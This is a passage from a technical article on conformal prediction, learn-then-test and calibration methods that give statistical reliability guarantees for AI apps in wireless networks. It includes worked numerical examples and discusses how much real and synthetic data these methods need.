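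This matters less for a demodulator than for an AI app. Cohen and colleagues observe that a receiver collects new pilots and recalibrates for every frame, so lucky and unlucky draws average out. An operator who calibrates an app once and then runs it for months depends on a single draw. Simeone and Romano review a stricter method, risk-controlling prediction sets, which keeps the miss rate below the target for a chosen proportion of calibration sets, such as 95%.

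Exchangeability fails under distribution shift, when conditions in use differ from those in which the engineer collected the calibration data. Simeone and Romano give a bound on the damage for independent data:

$$P(y \in C(x)) \geq 1-\alpha-2\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\mathrm{TV}(p_i,p).$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of calibration example $i$ in setting the threshold, $p_i$ is the distribution that produced it, and $p$ is the distribution in use. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If every calibration example comes from a distribution at a distance of 0.02 from $p$, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 86%. At a distance of 0.45, it falls to zero.

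The formula justifies giving more weight to recent examples when conditions drift. It is harder to use as a safety check, because the operator would need to know how far conditions have moved. An operator with enough new labelled data to measure that could recalibrate instead.

### Valid sets and informative sets

A prediction set that always contains all four symbols has perfect coverage but is useless. Simeone and colleagues therefore distinguish validity from informativeness, and conformal prediction guarantees only validity. For the unlicensed transmitter, an inaccurate model could produce a set so wide that the only safe power is too low to be useful.

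A prediction set can be large because of aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Simeone and Romano explain that even an ideal predictor, which knows the true probabilities, needs larger sets when the outcome is more random (aleatoric uncertainty). They also cite a bound on average set size that increases with the model's generalization error, the gap between its performance on new data and on its training data. More training data can reduce this gap, so it reflects epistemic uncertainty. The operator therefore cannot tell from the set alone whether to request more pilots or lower the data rate. Comparing set sizes before and after adding pilots would help, as would measuring the disagreement within an ensemble, subject to the problems that Wimmer and colleagues found.

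Raina, Simmons and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, examine whether calibration improves a network's performance. They consider a user who can choose among several channels. A neural network estimates the probability that each channel will be in outage, meaning unable to support the data rate the user needs. The user checks the channels in turn and takes the first whose estimate is below a threshold, or the last channel if none qualifies. They prove that if the user already chooses the best threshold, recalibrating the estimates cannot lower the user's outage probability further.

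The reason is that recalibration adds no information about the channel. It changes the estimates but normally keeps their order, so any group of channels that passes a threshold on the new scale also passes some threshold on the old one. The proof depends on this order, although the theorem does not state the condition. Recalibration that reversed the order would help a model that ranked good channels as bad. The two methods the team tested, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, normally preserve the order.

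In a simulation with four channels, the original and recalibrated models reached the same minimum outage probability, the original at a threshold of 0.5 and the recalibrated one at 0.001. Raina and colleagues found that the benefit of calibration lies in choosing the threshold, which an engineer with an uncalibrated model has to find by trial. With a perfectly calibrated model and plenty of channels, a user who accepts only channels with an estimated outage probability below 1% will have an outage probability of at most 1%. With few channels, a strict threshold can reject them all and leave the user with the last one.

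This result is compatible with Simeone's position because it limits how informative a recalibrated model can be without affecting validity. It weakens any suggestion that calibration alone will make a network perform better. It also narrows the contrast between calibration and trial and error. The team did not test conformal prediction, but that method itself searches for a threshold on held-out data, and its correction for the limited number of examples makes the guarantee possible.

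To get smaller sets at the same coverage, an operator therefore needs a better model, more informative measurements or a score that makes fuller use of the model's output. The unlicensed transmitter gained power through such a score, which used sample predictions that a single best guess leaves out. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, Zhang and Bates (2026) prove that, in standard classification problems and up to error terms, the reduction in set size from additional information obeys a data processing inequality, the principle that processing data cannot create information. This gives operators a theoretical basis for comparing set sizes with and without a new sensor to estimate what the sensor contributes.

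Often the operator cannot let the set grow at all. A base station may have time to test only two or three radio beams before choosing one. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications*, a study that Simeone co-wrote, call the lack of control over set size a "fundamental limitation" of conventional conformal prediction in such applications. They reverse the procedure by fixing the size of the set first and then estimating its probability of missing the true answer. If $s_1,\dots,s_m$ are the calibration scores and $q$ is the score of the most likely answer left out, the basic estimate is

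$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{s_1+\dots+s_m+q}{(m+1)\,q}.$$

With 99 calibration scores that average 0.2, the estimated miss probability is 11% when $q$ is 2 and 6% when $q$ is 4. A higher $q$ means the best excluded answer is less plausible, so the estimate falls.

The guarantee for this estimate is weaker than a bound for each input. It keeps an average from exceeding one, where each miss counts as one divided by the estimated miss probability. A miss therefore counts 100 if the estimate was 1% and 2 if it was 50%. In simulations with eight beams and a budget of one to three, the model's own estimates gave averages well above one, while the conformal estimates gave averages below one. But the basic conformal estimate was so cautious that its squared error was larger than that of the model's own estimates. A refined version kept the guarantee and came close to the accuracy of the model's own estimates.

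## 2025 and 2026: guarantees over the working life of an AI app

*Conformal Calibration*, an April 2025 paper by Simeone and colleagues, extended the argument from single predictions to everything an operator does with an app it has bought. They call current practice "best-effort train-and-deploy", in which a controller high in the network picks an app assuming that its training data resemble current traffic and radio conditions. They want the operator to set a limit for each key performance indicator, state how often the network may miss it, and require the app to meet both conditions. For example, delay might have to stay below 1 millisecond for at least 99.99% of users, or a virtual reality service might have to exceed 1 gigabit per second at least 90% of the time.

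Simeone made the same case to a telecoms audience in *Beyond best effort*, an ITU webinar on 17 June 2025. On the same day, King's College London announced the CONTRACT grant, from a scheme that pays up to €2.5 million over five years. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, CONTRACT will develop ways to calibrate apps before deployment and to monitor KPIs and conflicts between apps during use. It will also use synthetic data from a digital twin of the network.

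The controller only changes the settings that the vendor exposes, such as how fairly a scheduler treats different users, and processes the app's outputs. None of this involves retraining the vendor's model.

### Testing settings before deployment

Engineers usually try several settings on test data and keep the one with the best result. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, explain that this can favour settings that were merely lucky. Suppose an operator allows a scheduler to break a delay limit in up to 30% of test episodes, and that each of 20 candidate settings has a true rate of 35%. If the operator tests each setting on 50 independent episodes, the best result will typically be about 22%, and the operator will deploy that setting believing that its rate is well below the 30% allowed.

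Learn-then-test, a method that Simeone's group adopted from statistics, starts from the hypothesis that every setting is unreliable. It keeps a setting only if the data give strong evidence against that hypothesis. Twenty tests offer twenty chances of a mistaken approval, so each test has to be stricter. To keep the chance of any mistaken approval at 10%, the simplest correction allows each test 0.5%. A standard test measures the evidence by

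$$p = e^{-2n(\alpha - r)^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerated rate and $r$ is a lower rate observed over $n$ episodes. With 200 episodes and a tolerated rate of 30%, a setting passes only if its observed rate is about 18% or less. The test will not approve a setting with an observed rate of 25%, although that setting may well be acceptable.

Ordinary learn-then-test fixes the number of episodes in advance. The adaptive version works in rounds, and a blog post from King's College London explains that the experimenter can decide after each round whether to keep testing particular settings or stop. It treats evidence as winnings from a bet. The bettor starts with one unit for each setting and, after each episode, multiplies it by

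$$1 - \mu(L - \alpha),$$

where $L$ is 1 if the scheduler broke the limit and 0 if it did not, and $\mu$ is the size of the stake. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\mu = 1$, the winnings grow by a factor of 1.3 after a success and shrink to 0.3 of their value after a violation. If the true violation rate is 30% or more, they do not grow on average, so large winnings are evidence that the setting is reliable. With 20 settings and a 10% chance of error, the winnings must reach 200. A setting that never breaks the limit gets there in 21 episodes, and the operator can spend the remaining effort on other settings.

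Simeone and colleagues compared the two versions on a scheduler with one setting for fairness between users and another for transmission power. The controller had to keep the average delay of high-priority users below a limit, with at most a 10% chance of error. Among the approved settings, it chose the one with the lowest product of energy and delay for everyone else. With the same amount of calibration data, only the adaptive version could approve settings for limits below 7 milliseconds. It also found settings with a much lower energy-delay product.

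The 10% in this example is the chance that the calibration data make the test give a wrong result, not the share of packets that arrive late. If the result is wrong, the chosen setting may break the limit for as long as it is in use. Simeone and colleagues do not clearly distinguish the chance of a wrong result from the share of late packets when they illustrate the method with a delay that exceeds 1 millisecond with probability at most 0.00001. To limit the share of late packets, an operator has to use that share as the quantity tested.

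### Adjusting the threshold during use

Approval before deployment is valid only while conditions resemble those in the calibration data. It also cannot show how two separately calibrated apps will affect each other. The controller therefore measures the KPI during use and adjusts the app in response.

The method is the online conformal prediction that Simeone's group had already used for channel prediction, applied now to any KPI. The prediction set contains every answer to which the model gives a confidence above a threshold $\lambda_t$. After each step the controller measures the loss $R_t$ and computes

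$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - \eta(R_t - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target for the average loss and $\eta$ is the step size.

Simeone and colleagues tested this on beam selection. A base station with many antennas can transmit along any beam on a fixed list, but testing them all takes too many pilot signals. So an AI model proposes a shortlist, users report how well they receive each beam on it, and the base station uses the best one. The loss is the share of signal quality a user misses out on because the shortlist left out a better beam.

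Suppose the model gives four beams confidences of 0.45, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.06, and the threshold is 0.20. The shortlist contains the first two. If the third beam was in fact the best and the user loses half the possible signal quality, then with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$ the new threshold is

$$0.20 - 0.05 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = 0.18.$$

If the confidences were the same at the next step, the shortlist would include the third beam. If the user had lost nothing, the threshold would have risen to 0.205, which tends to shorten the shortlist and use fewer pilots.

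Adding up the updates over $T$ steps shows why the average loss approaches the target:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t - \alpha = \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_{T+1}}{\eta T}.$$

If the threshold stays within a range about one unit wide, the average loss after 10,000 steps exceeds the target by at most about 0.002, however conditions change and even if an adversary chooses the data. This guarantee requires a sufficiently cautious option. A shortlist of every beam has zero loss, so the threshold cannot fall forever. But in an overloaded cell, every available setting may break a delay limit, and then the threshold keeps falling while the average loss stays too high.

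In the beam test, the average loss settled at the 10% target. A "localized" version, which lets the threshold vary with the input, met the same target with shorter shortlists. The controller can measure the loss only by testing every beam, which a working network would do only occasionally. Simeone and colleagues cite a variant of the method designed for such intermittent feedback.

### Averages and runs of failures

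Because the guarantee during use is an average over time, failures can come in runs. A network that is allowed to miss a delay limit 0.01% of the time could miss it for about 53 consecutive minutes and still meet the guarantee for the year.

The update rule shortens such runs. With the values above and a total loss at every step, the threshold falls by 0.045 per step, so the shortlist contains every beam after at most about 23 steps. That takes about a quarter of a second at 10 milliseconds per step, or 23 seconds if the controller measures the loss only once every 100 steps. But the rule lowers the threshold only after a failure, and after a run of successes it raises the threshold until losses return, because its target loss is above zero.

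A short run of failures in beam selection slows a download, but in remote control of a crane it could delay the stop command until too late. The operator of a safety-critical function therefore needs a limit on consecutive failures and a fallback that works without the AI app, such as a crane that stops by itself when it loses contact. Counting a loss only when three packets in a row are late would target the dangerous events, but it would only limit their average frequency, not rule them out.

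Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision Making with Multi-Level Reliability Guarantees*, propose a single policy with several guarantees, such as a high data rate 85% of the time and a lower one 99% of the time. One guarantee can be too few because two policies can guarantee the same rate 80% of the time and yet differ greatly in the worst 2% of cases. Their simulated transmitter divides its power between a weak but dependable channel and a stronger one that is sometimes blocked. Making the second guarantee stricter lowered both guaranteed rates, including the one for ordinary cases. The method limits how bad failures are, but not whether they cluster in time. It also assumes that the designer knows the probabilities involved, and Farzaneh and Simeone leave a version calibrated on finite data to future work.

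### Asking what another app would have done

After a traffic surge, an operator may want to know whether a different scheduler would have left shorter queues. The network has records only for the scheduler it ran, which the controller did not choose at random. Simeone and colleagues consider a choice between round robin, which serves users in turn, and a scheduler that favours users with good channels. If the controller mostly chose round robin in quiet periods, the records will make round robin look better than it is.

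The remedy is conformal prediction with reweighted calibration data. Suppose 90% of the round-robin records come from quiet periods and 10% from busy ones, while the periods the operator is asking about were 20% quiet and 80% busy. Each quiet record then gets a weight of $0.2/0.9 \approx 0.22$ and each busy record a weight of $0.8/0.1 = 8$. The weighted records have the same mix of conditions as the periods in question, and the method uses them to compute an interval for the queue that round robin would have left.

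In Simeone and colleagues' example, ordinary conformal intervals missed some of the true queue lengths, while the reweighted intervals contained them. But reweighting needs a lot of data, because with these weights 100 records are only as informative as about 16 equally weighted ones. If the controller never ran round robin in busy periods, no weighting can make up for the missing evidence.

In *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2025) use reweighting to calibrate an app in advance for conditions from which the operator has no data. A neural network learns the weights from descriptions of the conditions, such as whether users are walking or driving. The approach assumes that only the mix of inputs changes, not the relationship between an input and its correct answer. Coverage depends on how well the network estimates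 the weights.

### Correcting synthetic data with a few real labels

Calibration before, during and after use requires measurements from the network in question. In their review, first published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026, Simeone and Romano treat the scarcity of such data as the root of the problem. Tao, Xu and colleagues, including Simeone, argue in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) that the main constraint on AI in engineering is the lack of data from the specific system, and "rarely model capacity".

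A digital twin can generate as much data as the operator wants, but the data inherit its errors. It may simplify the shapes of buildings, for example, and guess what their walls are made of. Simeone and Romano review a method called prediction-powered inference, which uses a few real labels to measure and remove the resulting bias. In its basic form, the estimate of an app's average loss is

$$\underbrace{\text{average synthetic loss}}_{\text{many unlabelled cases}} + \underbrace{\text{average of (true loss} - \text{synthetic loss)}}_{\text{few labelled cases}}.$$

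Suppose an operator has recorded the traffic in 10,000 episodes but knows whether the app broke its delay limit in only 100 others. A twin replays the 10,000 episodes and estimates a violation rate of 20%. In the 100 labelled episodes, the true rate is 27% but the twin's estimate is 21%, so the twin underestimates the rate by about 6 points. Adding those 6 points to the 20% gives a corrected estimate of 26%.

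The benefit depends on how often the twin mislabels individual episodes. If it mislabels 10 of the 100, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the real labels alone, which is the same improvement as doubling the number of real labels. If it mislabels 30 but has the same overall bias, the standard error rises to 5.4 points, and the operator would do better without the twin. Simeone and Romano therefore include a factor that sets how much the estimate relies on synthetic labels, and Farzaneh and Simeone describe a way to learn this factor from the data in their monograph. In the limit of very strict error levels, this adaptive method needs no more real labels than either ignoring the synthetic labels or giving them full weight.

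The monograph tests this on a scheduler, using an artificial evaluator made by shrinking the true losses slightly and adding a small bias. This checks the statistics but doesn't show how accurate a real twin would be. The correction also assumes that the unlabelled cases come from the same conditions as the labelled ones. It can therefore fix wrong outcomes for real traffic, but it can't fix a twin that generates unrealistic traffic.

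Engineers can also train models on synthetic data, but Tao and colleagues stress that only real data can show whether this helps. Their test compares a model trained on real data with one trained on both real and synthetic data, and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In experiments that included packet scheduling and radio maps, it identified useful synthetic data with substantially fewer real samples than a sequential test of the average difference. It needs fewer samples because it assumes that synthetic data never make the model worse on average, which is awkward for an operator who worries that they might.

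### Calibration data for 99.99% reliability

Simeone and Romano give a rule of thumb for conformal prediction. For a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, the operator typically needs between $10/\alpha$ and $100/\alpha$ calibration examples. Here is the rule applied to the two targets in *Conformal Calibration*:

| Target | Tolerated miss rate | Calibration examples |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality rate above 1 Gbit/s, 90% of the time | 0.1 | 100 to 1,000 |
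| Delay below 1 ms for 99.99% of users | 0.0001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |

The method needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ examples, as Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*. For the delay target, that is 9,999. With fewer, the method again has to return every possible answer. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025), which deals with rare, high-impact events, describes this result as "of no practical utility".

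Using the minimum number of examples is also a poor choice, because the threshold then depends on the single worst example. For continuous scores, the true miss rate then has about a 14% chance of being more than double the target. With 100,000 examples, the chance is about 0.5%. Learn-then-test is similarly demanding, since an operator would need about 53,000 independent trials without a violation to approve one of 20 settings at this level with a 10% chance of error.

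A cell that gets one independent measurement from each of 200 users an hour would take three weeks to collect 100,000 examples and seven months to collect a million. Conditions would change in the meantime, and at this level even a very small change greatly weakens the guarantee. Under Simeone and Romano's formula for distribution shift, a total variation distance of only 0.00005 between calibration and use doubles the guaranteed limit on the miss rate.

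An operator with 1,000 such cells could collect 100,000 examples in half an hour. This might satisfy the target as Simeone and colleagues word it, since the target concerns an average share of users. But the guarantee would then be an average over cells, and a single cell could perform badly even if the guarantee held.

Synthetic data cannot fully close the gap. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025), a method that Simeone and Romano review, builds its prediction set as

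$$\bigl(C_{\alpha}^{\text{real+synthetic}} \cup C_{\alpha+\epsilon}^{\text{real}}\bigr) \cap C_{\alpha}^{\text{real}}.$$

The first set uses both real and synthetic data at the target miss rate. The second uses only real data at a higher miss rate, which keeps coverage at or above $1-\alpha-\epsilon$ however bad the synthetic data are. The third ensures that the result is never larger than the set from real data alone.

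With 999 real examples, the guardrail is informative only if its miss rate is at least 0.001. The operator can therefore guarantee 99.9% coverage regardless of the twin's quality, but this guarantee allows ten times as many misses as the 99.99% target. Coverage may well reach the target if the twin is accurate enough. To confirm that, the operator would have to check the twin on events that happen once in 10,000 cases, which requires the real data the operator lacks. Synthetic data are much more promising for the virtual reality target, where a few dozen real examples already support a useful guardrail.

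### Estimating reliability on a fixed budget

When a reliability target requires a set too large for an operator to use, the post-hoc method of Su and colleagues estimates the risk of using a smaller one. Besides beam selection, the team tested the method on interference detection and on locating users close to a large antenna array. In the location task, the base station focuses its beam on an estimated distance, and the operator specifies how much signal strength a user may lose. This limit determines the range of distances the beam can serve, and the method estimates the probability that the user is outside that range.

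The model's own confidence predicted misses poorly in the location test. Many actual misses had an estimated probability close to zero, and the squared error was markedly higher than that of the conformal estimates, unlike in the beam test.

The paper also covers budgets that apply on average, which let a base station test more beams for difficult users and fewer for easy ones. For these budgets, it gives one miss probability for all users, with a guarantee that the figure is high enough for a chosen proportion of calibration sets, such as 90%.

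Post-hoc estimation still needs data. With $m$ calibration examples, the formula for the basic estimate gives a miss probability of at least $1/(m+1)$, or about 0.1% with 1,000 examples. An operator would again need at least 9,999 examples to get an estimate of 0.01%.

A controller could use such an estimate to decide when to hand a decision to a conventional algorithm or a person. Other groups are working on the same idea. In *Networks That Ask for Help*, an IEEE talk given in Ontario in July 2026, Omar Alhussein of Khalifa University described a language model that turns an operator's instructions into network configurations. The system uses the model's uncertainty to decide whether to deploy a configuration or consult the operator, and its uncertainty about individual words to decide which question to ask. Alhussein's group works with an open-source 5G testbed, whereas Simeone and Romano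 still list thorough analyses of real-world deployments as future work.
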